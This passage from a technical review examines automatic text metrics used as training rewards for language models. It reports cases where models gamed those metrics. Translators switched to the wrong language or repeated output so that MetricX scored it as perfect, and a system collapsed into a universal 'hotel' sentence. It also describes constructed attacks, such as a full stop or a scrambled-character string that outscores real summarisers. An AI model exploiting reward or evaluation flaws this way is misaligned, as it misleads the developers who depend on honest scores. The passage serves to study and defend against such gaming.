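| Imitation, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own chatbot version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The results with random rewards resolve the objection that Choshen and colleagues raised. Random rewards barely changed Qwen2.5-7B and made the smaller Qwen model worse, so BLEU must have supplied useful information. The BLEU reward achieved almost 90% of the reward model's improvement for Qwen2.5-7B and about 60% for the smaller Qwen model, and it did slightly better than the reward model for Llama. BLEU was also up to 48 times faster to compute per answer.

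Training a model to imitate the references worked better than training it on a BLEU reward for the same number of steps on both Qwen models, and about equally well on Llama. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are hard to compare fairly, but these scores alone give little reason to prefer a BLEU reward to imitation. Factual accuracy may be a better reason. In an automatic check of factual claims against web searches, the model trained on BLEU beat both the imitation model and the one trained with the reward model on two of three question sets.

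In a small human evaluation, two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen the outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second rater preferred the reward model's version in the other 47.5%, so if that rater called more than 5% of pairs a tie, the BLEU-trained model lost more often than it won. The two raters also agreed only moderately with each other. These results rule out a collapse like the one ROUGE caused in 2017, but they do not establish that the two models are equally good.

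After the training, the larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52%, although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. With the reward model, the most common opening was "Sure!". Since BLEU gave no credit for "Certainly!", this can hardly be gaming. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a slight tendency the models already had, which seems very similar to the peakiness effect. They removed these openings before the human comparison so that the raters couldn't recognise the models.

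### Why other recent results are worse

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the BLEU experiment with more prompts and different references. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts, with answers by GPT-4o mini as references. The model's average on five benchmarks rose from 11.6 to 31.6 with a BLEU reward, compared with 12.6 with random rewards, 36.3 with imitation and 37.3 with a reward model. BLEU thus achieved 78% of the reward model's improvement, down from almost 90% in the earlier study. The methods ranked in the same order on the 3B model. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had little reason to get the best out of BLEU.

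Training with ROUGE as the reward did harm in another experiment. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also used GRPO, on about 29,500 prompts, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The team included the lead author of *BLEUBERI*.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 |
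| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 2.62 |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 2.47 |
| Imitation | 2.59 | 2.57 |
| Reward model that uses no references | 3.99 | 3.79 |

The models got worse with either ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward. BERTScore is a learned metric, so the problem isn't limited to metrics that count matching words. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, which Li and colleagues think inflated the reward model's result, but this probably doesn't explain all of the drop with ROUGE-L.

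The choice of metric probably doesn't explain the difference from *BLEUBERI* either. When Chang and colleagues replaced BLEU, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 34.3 to 44.2 with BERTScore and to 41.6 with a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L.

A more likely explanation is that the two studies' references differed in quality relative to the starting models. Chang and colleagues began with base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training as assistants. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, the Qwen base model produced a programming exercise with some Korean in it, so nearly any sensible reference would be an improvement. Li and colleagues began with "Instruct" models, which already answered well. The references in that study were Reddit posts, the output of an early OpenAI model, and documents from the web, and rewarding a good model for resembling weaker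 answers will make it worse. Training the models to imitate those references also lowered their grades, and lowered the 3B model's grades much more than ROUGE-L did.

The details only partly fit this explanation. The 1.5B model's grade fell most with ROUGE-L on the Reddit questions, from 3.61 to 2.66, and the imitation model was also furthest below the original on those questions. But the 3B model's losses were about the same on all three collections.

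*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) checked how often ROUGE and human raters preferred the same summary of a Reddit post. They agreed on about 57% of pairs from models trained by imitation, but only about 50%, the level of chance, for pairs from a better model trained on human preferences. People preferred the better model's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. Once a system writes better than its references, closer resemblance to them no longer indicates quality.

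Stiennon and colleagues also used ROUGE to select the best of a growing number of candidate summaries. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected with reward models. The model was not trained during this process, so it could not have learned to exploit ROUGE. Quality stopped improving because higher ROUGE scores no longer identified better summaries.

### Testing references, prompts and pressure

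*BLEUBERI* includes some direct tests of these factors, all with Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 training prompts. The first varied the source of the references.

| References written by | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| Original collection (people and language models) | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
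| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The untrained model scored 34.3, so the Gemini references were practically useless, although chatbot users ranked Gemini first among these models at the time. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the main training setup capped the trained model's answers at 512, which left no room for many of the references' details. References by Llama, a much weaker model, worked almost as well as Claude's. The references needed to be better than the base model's answers and of a suitable length, but the strength of the model that wrote them otherwise made little difference. Combining references from five sources, including the original collection, worked better than using references by any single language model, but slightly worse than using the original collection alone.

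The choice of prompts mattered more than the choice among most of these authors. Training on the prompts where the base model had the lowest BLEU scores raised the average to 45.3. Random prompts gave 40.7, and the prompts with the highest initial scores gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. This would be expected if training on BLEU mainly teaches a model to stop giving irrelevant or badly formed answers. Where the answers already resemble the reference, the remaining differences are mostly in wording, which BLEU measures poorly.

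It remains unclear how much optimisation a BLEU reward can withstand with modern models. The main *BLEUBERI* run used only 40,000 sampled answers. When the number of prompts rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the score from BLEU training went from 45.3 to 44.6, while the score from training with a reward model rose from 44.1 to 45.9. The differences are small, and the larger set was less difficult on average, so this is only a hint that models have less to learn from BLEU. Chang and colleagues say they did not fully explore training time. Jiang and colleagues and Li and colleagues used more prompts and got worse results, but both also changed the references, and Li and colleagues changed the starting models and the metric too. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of longer training.

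Changing what the formula counts can also help. The competing method of Jiang and colleagues still rewards overlap with a reference, but only for important words. A language model first lists the key points of the reference and picks keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all. The reward for a key point is

$$\frac{\text{LCS}(K_z, K_y)}{\max\big(|K_z|,\,|K_y|\big)}$$

where K_z and K_y are the keywords found in the reference and in the answer, in order and with repetitions, and LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence. Dividing by the larger count has the same effect as in GLEU: leaving keywords out lowers the reward, and so does repeating them too often. Half of the total reward comes from these keywords and half from automatic checks of length and formatting.

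With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B reached 39.8, compared with 31.6 with BLEU and 37.3 with the reward model. The method used three references per prompt, which may account for some of the gain. The reward can also be gamed, since a bare list of the right keywords in the right order would earn the full content score. The training objective penalizes moving away from the starting model, and this penalty discourages such lists more than the reward formula does.

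## Do learned metrics resist optimisation better than overlap metrics?

Learned metrics resist some of the tricks that work on overlap metrics, but they are no safer under heavy optimisation and can fail more completely. In one 2026 experiment, a translation model trained only on a learned metric wrote in the wrong language more than 90% of the time.

The main advantage of learned metrics is that they give credit for paraphrase. Their main weakness is that training only constrains their scores on text similar to the training examples, so their scores on other text may not be sensible.

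### How learned metrics produce a score

BERTScore needs no human ratings. A language model turns each word of the candidate and the reference into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about money and another in a sentence about rivers. The metric then looks for each word's closest match in the other text. *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024), a survey, gives formulas for recall and precision that amount to

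$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; r_i\cdot c_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\; r_i\cdot c_j$$

where r_i and c_j are the vectors of the reference and candidate words, and |r| and |c| are the numbers of words. All vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine. The usual score is the F1 of the two.

In the earlier reference, "The committee approved the budget late on Friday", if the cosine is 0.97 between "approved" and "passed" and 0.93 between "approved" and "rejected", and all the other words match perfectly, the sentence with "passed" scores 0.996 and the one with "rejected" 0.991. This improves on BLEU, which gives both the same score, but the sentence that reverses the decision still scores only half a point out of 100 lower than the correct paraphrase.

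*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) predicts a human rating. It starts from BERT, a language model that reads the reference and the candidate together and condenses the pair into one vector. A final layer turns that vector into a score, and training adjusts the whole network to bring the score close to the ratings people gave.

Human ratings were scarce (the training set for the 2017 WMT metrics contest had only 5,360), so Sellam and colleagues first trained BLEURT on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs. They made the pairs by altering Wikipedia passages, either replacing words, dropping words, or translating the text into another language and back. For each pair, BLEURT was trained to predict BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, among other signals. On the 2017 data, its Kendall's tau with human ratings was 0.625, against 0.580 for the better of two versions of BERTScore and 0.324 for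 sentence-level BLEU.

Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced COMET in *COMET* (2020). According to *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), a multilingual encoder produces a vector for each token of the source, candidate and reference. A second layer merges these into one vector per text, and a further network predicts the rating. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains that the quality-estimation version omits the reference from the input. Google's MetricX-24 can work with or without a reference.

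The human ratings mostly come from past translation contests, so they cover the kinds of errors found in contest entries. Few entrants would submit Korean when the task was to translate into Chinese, so the ratings may include hardly any examples of that mistake. Sellam and colleagues warned that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to distinguish the best systems of 2019. They also dropped words from their artificial sentences, partly to prepare BLEURT for empty or truncated output, but developers can only prepare a metric for faults they think of.

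### A full stop that outscores every summariser

With BERTScore's default settings, a single full stop scores higher than the output of any summarisation system listed in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring* (Mu and Lim, 2022). The full stop averages about 0.892 when compared with natural sentences, while the best of those systems, SimCLS, scores 0.8885 on CNN/Daily Mail.

When the candidate is a single full stop, every word of the reference has to match it. The formula allows this because one candidate word can be the closest match for any number of reference words. BLEU's clipping and METEOR's one-to-one pairing both prevent such repeated matching.

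An F1 of 0.892 also requires close matches. Precision cannot exceed 1, so recall must be at least 0.892/(2 − 0.892), or 0.805. The average reference word therefore has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a full stop. Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore's values fall within a much narrower range in practice. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the metric, tentatively attributes this to the geometry of the vectors that language models learn. Scores for real summarisers are also high and close together. The weakest system that Mu and Lim list scores 0.864, only 2.4 points below the best.

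BERTScore has an optional rescaling that spreads the scores out:

$$\hat{F} = \frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

Here b is the average score of a million pairs of randomly matched sentences. If b is 0.83, the full stop's score falls from 0.892 to 0.36, and SimCLS's from 0.8885 to 0.34. Neither score looks nearly perfect any more, but the full stop still ranks first because rescaling is linear and cannot change the order of two systems. *BERTScore* recommends rescaling only to make scores more readable.

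A full stop on its own scores zero on ROUGE, so a team that reported both metrics would notice. Mu and Lim therefore built a longer text that scores well on both. For ROUGE, they trained a small neural model to predict which words of an article would appear in its reference summary. About three-quarters of the words in a reference summary also occur in the article. Their program then copied the longest run of predicted words from the article, crossed those words off, and repeated until only very short runs remained. The results include "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The."

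For BERTScore, the researchers searched for a string of punctuation and control characters that would score as well as a real summary. They used a genetic algorithm that kept a population of ten strings, recombined and mutated the best, and ran for up to 2,000 generations, scoring the strings against one reference summary. They then repeated the search on the summary that the resulting string matched worst. After about five rounds, the string scored well against almost any summary.

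The two parts were easy to combine. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so if the scrambled characters take up all of them, the broken sentences that follow don't affect BERTScore. ROUGE discards the scrambled characters because they contain no letters or digits. The table shows BERTScore multiplied by 100.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 86.44 |
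| BART (2020) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS (2021) | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 88.85 |
| Scrambled characters and broken sentences | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 87.80 |
| The same, with shorter runs allowed | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 87.80 |

The attack beats every listed system on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. It also beats two respectable summarisers from 2018 and 2019 on BERTScore, but not the best ones. ROUGE-2 resists the attack somewhat better, as it did Sjöbergh's word chains.

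Nobody would publish such text by accident, and a check for long runs of odd characters would catch it. A more general check is harder to design. Mu and Lim tried a grammar-correction program, which ranked the attack last of seven systems but ranked the pointer-generator, the weakest summariser on ROUGE, second.

### Training a translator on BLEURT or BERTScore

The first experiments in training on learned metrics were fairly encouraging. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained translation models on BLEURT and, for comparison, on smoothed BLEU. For each sentence, the model produced ten candidates, and the metric picked out the best and the worst. Training then minimised

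$$\max\big(0,\; m - s(\text{best}) + s(\text{worst})\big)$$

where s is the model's own score for a candidate and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the model prefers the best candidate to the worst by at least m. Each cell in the table gives BLEU, then BLEURT.

| Translation into English from | Before | Trained on BLEU | Trained on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21, 0.167 | 30.98, 0.164 | 28.94, 0.195 |
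| Romanian | 34.11, 0.069 | 34.47, 0.071 | 34.17, 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20, 0.086 | 35.11, 0.094 | 33.07, 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81, 0.154 | 28.92, 0.174 | 20.75, 0.202 |

BLEURT rose for all four languages, but BLEU fell for three, including an eight-point drop for Japanese. Freer wording alone could explain the drop in BLEU.

Shu and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers to compare outputs for German, Russian and Japanese, with 50 sentences per pair of models in each language. Across the three languages, the workers preferred the BLEURT-trained model for coverage (how much of the meaning survives) in 23% of cases and the original model in 17%. The split was 24% to 22% for adequacy and even for fluency. Shu and colleagues call the coverage result a clear sign of improvement, but the difference is about nine sentences out of 150. The BLEU-trained model did at least as well against the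 original, winning 26% to 16% on adequacy. When the workers compared the two trained models directly, the BLEURT-trained one was slightly ahead on adequacy and coverage.

So BLEURT training did no obvious harm, even where it lowered BLEU by eight points, but the evidence that it helped is weak. Shu and colleagues also noticed that rare words could affect BLEURT scores strangely. They constructed two translations that differed only in a basketball player's surname, which was wrong in at least one of them, and BLEURT gave them very different scores.

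In *BERTTune*, Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi (2021) trained on BERTScore instead. A metric normally needs a finished sentence, but choosing words one by one breaks the chain of calculations that training relies on. They therefore used "soft" predictions, which keep the model's uncertainty between words, so that the score changes smoothly as the model changes. Across four language pairs, BERTScore rose by up to 0.76 points and BLEU by up to 0.58. The rise in both scores is reassuring, but gains this small do little to test whether BERTScore resists optimisation. Mu and Lim point out that soft predictions might also help an attacker, who could use the smooth score to work out directly which changes would raise it.

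By contrast, the English–German system that Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT in 2023 collapsed into repeating its sentence about a hotel. They called such sentences "universal translations" because BLEURT rates them highly against almost any reference. Mu and Lim's scrambled string has the same property under BERTScore, but they searched for it, while the hotel sentence emerged from ordinary training.

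It isn't clear why one BLEURT experiment collapsed and the other did not. Shu and colleagues may have avoided collapse because their method stops pushing two candidates apart once the margin between them is large enough, and because they saved the model version that scored best on separate validation data. Yan and colleagues used minimum risk training, which has no such margin. But the two experiments also differed in translation direction, so the training method may not fully explain the result.

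### Training without references: WALAR

Quality estimation is useful for rare languages, where human translations are scarce, but it leaves the score with no fixed reference translation to compare the output with. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a language model trains on such a score. Their reward was MetricX-24, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

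They first list four faults that MetricX barely penalises. Each example below is supposed to be a Chinese translation of the same English sentence about gymnastics safety.

| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| A translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an added claim that athletes can concentrate on training | −2.05 |
| A Chinese translation, followed by the same translation again | −2.91 |

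None of these loses more than about an eighth of the scale. xCOMET, a later relative of COMET, gave the Korean version 97.9 out of 100. Liu and colleagues report that an output that copies the source can get a perfect score.

The repeated translation exploits MetricX's input format. The metric can also accept a reference, which its developers attach to the end of the same input. When the model writes its translation twice, MetricX apparently treats the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matches perfectly. In a preliminary experiment, a model with half a billion parameters learned to do this every time, but larger models did not.

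Liu and colleagues then trained LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in *BLEUBERI*. With MetricX as the only reward, the share of output in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. The training objective included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but it was too weak to prevent this increase.

Their remedy, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward. The first looks for words in the source and the translation that correspond in meaning. An embedding model compares every source word with every word of the translation, and a pair counts only if the match passes a threshold in both directions. If the source has m words, the translation n and the number of matched pairs is k, the alignment score is

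$$A = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2k}{m+n}, \qquad P = \frac{k}{n}, \quad R = \frac{k}{m}$$

Added content lowers P, and omitted content lowers R. The second check uses a program that identifies the language. The complete reward is

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ \text{MetricX} + 20A & \text{if it is right} \end{cases}$$

MetricX is never below −25 and A is never negative, so output in the wrong language cannot score higher than output in the right one, as long as the program identifies the language correctly.

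The alignment check created a new loophole. A word copied from the source matches itself, so the model could raise A by leaving some words untranslated. The language program often missed these mixed sentences, so Liu and colleagues added another program to find the foreign words and mask them before scoring.

The table compares the rewards. The first two columns of figures are error counts. The BLEU and xCOMET scores are for translation from seven languages into many others, and anything in the wrong language here gets the minimum xCOMET score. The human references averaged 62 tokens.

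| Training reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With only the language check added, xCOMET rose by five points but BLEU fell by three, and Liu and colleagues blame the fall on content the model added. They write that the full reward did best on both metrics, but in their figures the version without word alignment scored slightly higher on xCOMET. A developer who relied on xCOMET alone would have chosen the model that added content.

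The same conflict appeared when they set the weight of the alignment score. Raising it from 0 to 20 increased BLEU on the validation set from 12.9 to 19.7, but made xCOMET and MetricX slightly worse. At 25, all three scores fell. They chose 20 based on BLEU, reasoning that a metric with fixed rules was more reliable for rare languages and that training on a neural metric could inflate neural scores.

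Over 1,414 language combinations, the full reward raised LLaMAX3's average BLEU from 17.3 to 19.5. Two other models improved by 0.5 and 1.0 points. People compared LLaMAX3's translations before and after training for two language pairs. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24%, with 34% ties. From English into Kannada, they preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the original in 10%, with 39% ties. The improvement was therefore real for these two pairs. But the reward only blocks faults the team had already seen, and longer training could produce others.

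### Other recent translation rewards

A reward model can also lose its value because the translator changes during training. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's Chinese–English subtitle translations from those of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they planned to improve. The reward model told them apart correctly 99.5% of the time.

When they trained Qwen on this reward, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's assessment of the translations improved at first and then got worse. Qwen had started to add content that was not in the source. The reward model's 99.5% accuracy did not prevent this, because the model had learned to recognise the faults of the original Qwen, and after some training Qwen no longer made them.

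Li and colleagues responded by retraining the reward model in rounds. After each round, it learned to distinguish the strong translations from Qwen's latest output and some older output. For subtitles, GPT-4o's average grade rose from 3.13 before training to 3.26 after the first round and 3.68 after the second, then fell to 3.53 after the third. The score from COMET-Kiwi, the quality-estimation version of COMET, kept rising in the third round. GPT-4o was not a neutral judge, because it had also written the strong translations, which it gave an average grade of 4.00.

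In a second experiment, on WMT data, they gave the reward model the additional task of predicting each translation's BLEU score. The table shows the Chinese-to-English results, with BLEU first and COMET-Kiwi second.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against weak translations only | 28.3, 69.9 | 27.7, 71.2 | 26.7, 73.3 |
| The same, plus predicted BLEU | 29.5, 70.2 | 32.9, 72.4 | 33.4, 73.6 |

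Training the original model to imitate the reference translations raised its BLEU score from 25.6 to 32.2. Without predicted BLEU as a training signal, BLEU and the learned metric moved further apart in each round, but both rose when the signal was included. Li and colleagues interpret the fall in BLEU without the signal as freer wording. That is possible, but they also added the signal because training without it was unstable.

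Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, had more success with a simple reward. They used the average of COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in any language. After about 3,000 training steps, translations from English scored higher on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, for all 13 languages tested. The gain was largest for Traditional Chinese, where people preferred the trained model in 68% of comparisons and the original in 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where the gains were smaller, people had no clear preference.

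This reward has the same loophole that Liu and colleagues found. An untranslated copy of the English source has the same LaBSE vector as the source, so it gets a perfect score on that half of the reward. The model evidently didn't exploit this. It was a dedicated translation system rather than a general language model, and training changed only a small set of added weights, so it probably almost never produced a copy that the reward could reinforce. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found that removing the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, which they also attributed to the small number of trainable weights.

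Longer training was riskier. For Tibetan, training for 3,000 steps raised chrF++ by 3 points, but a run of 10,000 steps lowered it from the original model's score of over 20 to below 2. By then, the candidates for each sentence were all getting nearly the same reward. GRPO divides each candidate's difference from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation, so a candidate 0.001 above average in a group with a standard deviation of 0.001 changes the model almost as much as one 0.1 above average in a group with a standard deviation of 0.1. Differences in reward too small to be meaningful therefore caused large changes to the model. Keeping the best version from earlier in the run avoided the damage.

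Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect that the larger model exploited the reward for Yoruba, where it gained 0.12 points on chrF++ but lost 0.006 on a reference-based version of COMET. Both changes are so small that they could also be noise.

### Language models as judges

Language models that grade text appear to share the weakness. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a survey and position paper, cites studies in which judges or reward models favoured long answers, confident answers and good style over content, or changed their verdict with the order of the answers. A system trained on such a judge can raise its grade by exploiting these biases. More detailed instructions may not help much, since two of the cited studies found that the prompt's level of detail had little effect on judges' performance. When Liu and colleagues used Gemini to grade WALAR's translations,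 they also took the precaution of replacing its grade with the minimum whenever a separate program detected the wrong language.

### Predictable and unpredictable failures

Gehrmann says that metrics that compare meaning greatly reduce one kind of gaming, in which systems pile up relevant words without forming fluent sentences. Consistent with this, training on ROUGE, an overlap metric, produced strings of fragments. Optimising learned metrics more often produces text that reads well but doesn't match the source, such as a translation into Korean or an invented remark about athletes.

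Direct comparisons show no general advantage for learned metrics as rewards. In the chatbot experiments, BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when the starting model was poor, and both BERTScore and ROUGE-L made good starting models worse.

Learned and overlap metrics differ most clearly in how people discover their flaws. Anyone who reads BLEU's formula can work out that rearranging the matched phrases doesn't change the score, and calculate how many arrangements get the same score. Papineni and colleagues anticipated repetition and very short output before any system had trained on the metric. Nobody could have found the hotel sentence by inspecting BLEURT's millions of weights. Yan and colleagues found it by training a system, and Mu and Lim needed thousands of generations of search to find their scrambled string. BERTScore falls in between, because its formula shows that one word can match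 a whole reference, but only a test could show how well a full stop does this.

The flaws of a learned metric can also be easier to reuse. To get a high BLEU score, a system must produce words that occur in the reference, so a single sentence works for every input only where the references are formulaic, as with "A man is playing". With a learned metric, training can find a universal translation, a single output that scores well whatever the input, and the system can then use it everywhere.

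Repairs to overlap metrics and learned metrics differ in the same way. The strict brevity penalty provably stops extra words in one sentence from making up for missing words in another. Retraining a learned metric on examples of a fault may correct its scores on those examples, but it also changes the network's other predictions, and no calculation shows that similar faults are gone. In WALAR's reward, only the language check comes with a guarantee. The check is a fixed rule outside the learned metric, but it still depends on another learned program to identify the language.

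## What protection comes from better references, combined scores and held-out checks?

Developers can block some kinds of gaming without changing a metric's formula. They can collect more varied references, combine several metrics, or keep one metric out of development and use it only as a check. These defences fail when the references or metrics share an error. At the 2025 WMT contest, an average of five metrics ranked one system first for translation from English into Egyptian Arabic, but human judges scored it 3.2 out of 100.

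### More references, or different ones

Extra references help BLEU less than expected because translators tend to make similar choices. Many translate phrase by phrase and produce "translationese", text that keeps traces of the original language in its word order and vocabulary. BLEU then gives higher scores to systems that translate just as literally.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tested several kinds of reference in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, using 22 English–German systems from the 2019 WMT contest. Professional linguists made a second translation of the test set's 1,997 sentences. Other linguists then paraphrased both translations and were told to change the wording and sentence structure as much as possible. In a trial without that instruction, they had changed too little to affect the scores.

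| References | Human rating of their accuracy (0–100) | BLEU's agreement with people (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Original, paraphrased | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Second, paraphrased | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Better-rated translation of each sentence | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| Both translations together | – | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases together | – | 0.79 |
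| All four together | – | 0.75 |

Twenty-two systems make 231 pairs, so a rise in tau from 0.72 to 0.79 means BLEU orders about eight more pairs correctly. One paraphrased reference did as well as any combination, and both translations together did slightly worse than the second alone. On the 2018 contest data, paraphrasing the reference raised tau from 0.75 to 0.91.

The most accurate references weren't the most useful. *BLEUBERI* similarly found that the best chatbot didn't write the best references. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters marked the paraphrases down partly because a restructured sentence is harder to check against the source.

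Paraphrasing the references works by removing easy matches. With the original references, the most common four-token match for the contest's best system was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrases, the most common matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the magnitude of an earthquake.

This matters most for systems that write more natural text than the references. Freitag and colleagues compared a basic system with two that had learned from additional German text. One used that text to create extra training pairs, and the other used it to rewrite finished translations.

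| System | Human rating | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With extra training pairs | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Scores against the original reference ranked the worst system first. Scores against the paraphrased reference put the systems in the right order, but with gaps of only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

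A metric's agreement with human ratings of finished systems is weak evidence that it will work well as a target for optimisation. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) tested this directly by tuning one English–German system on BLEU twice, once with standard references and once with paraphrased ones. The version tuned on paraphrases scored lower on standard BLEU (39.8 against 45.0), but people rated its quality higher (4.72 against 4.27). A team that looked only at standard BLEU would have discarded the better version. The paraphrased tuning set contained only text originally written in English, while the standard set also contained text translated into English, so the paraphrasing may not account for the whole difference.

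Paraphrased references don't fix BLEU's formula, though, which still doesn't distinguish a reversed meaning from a synonym. They also make scrambling a bigger problem, because a translation that scores 15 shares fewer word pairs with its reference than one that scores 45, so more of its scrambled versions get the same score.

Better references also cost more to produce. Freitag and colleagues recommend a single paraphrased reference because a set that combines the best paraphrases costs over twice as much. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) explored the cheaper option of generating paraphrases with software. Freitag and colleagues objected that such software mostly makes local changes and keeps the sentence structure.

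Errors in the references can also change which system wins. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems with clean references and then with seven kinds of deliberately damaged ones. Five kinds hardly changed the rankings. Swapping names and other entities made chrF and BERTScore each reverse the order of eight of the 36 pairs of systems, while xCOMET and MetricX reversed two or three. References in the wrong language barely changed chrF's ranking but shifted those of the learned metrics.

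### Why hiding the references is not enough

A system with access to the references can copy them or, like Smith and colleagues' program, search for text that matches them. Contest organisers therefore keep the references secret until the entries are in. WMT also uses fresh texts every year, such as news from February 2025 for the 2025 contest, so that models are less likely to have been trained on them.

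A system that can't see the reference r can still look for the candidate c with the highest expected score,

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[M(c,r)\big]$$

where M is the metric and the average runs over the references that people would plausibly write for that input. The system can learn what those look like from public examples. Any trick that works against most references therefore works against a hidden one too. Sjöbergh's word chains, the captions ending in "with a" and BLEURT's hotel sentence all scored well without access to the test references.

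Outsiders also can't reproduce a score while the references are secret. Once the organisers publish the references, as WMT does, the next contest needs a new test set.

### When can one score make up for another?

Depending on how a combined score is calculated, a system may have to do well on every metric, or it may be able to make up for a low score on one metric with a high score on another. Suppose one metric measures a translation's accuracy and another its fluency, both from 0 to 1. The last column below applies a pass-or-fail rule, which gives the fluency score if accuracy is at least 0.60 and zero otherwise.

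| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but a little clumsy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Polished, with invented details | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Polished, with fewer invented details | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

With a simple average, a system can raise its score by losing 0.20 of accuracy to gain 0.30 of fluency. With a geometric mean, as in BLEU, extreme trades lower the score but moderate ones can still raise it, and here both polished translations score higher than the sound one.

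Using the lowest component score as the combined score prevents a strong component from making up for a weak one, since only an improvement in the weakest component raises the result. But this method ignores improvements in the other components, and it needs all of them to be on comparable scales. If good translations usually get 0.4 for accuracy and 0.9 for fluency, the combined score will usually just be the accuracy score. Also, if one metric wrongly gives a sentence a very low score, that score can become the combined score.

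A pass-or-fail condition guarantees only a minimum standard. The third translation is exactly on the threshold and wins easily. Such conditions suit requirements with no useful middle ground, such as the output language. WALAR used one for that purpose and added its other two scores together. SPIDEr's equal weighting of SPICE and CIDEr likewise let a gain in one offset a loss in the other.

Mistakes in a check do more harm under a pass-or-fail rule. When Kocmi and colleagues ran a language-identification program on the 2025 WMT entries, it flagged 13 systems as producing the wrong language when translating into Serbian in Latin script. Failing them automatically would have rejected correct work, because much of the problem lay with the program. It tended to mistake the text for Croatian or Bosnian, but recognised the same translations as Serbian once the researchers converted them to Cyrillic.

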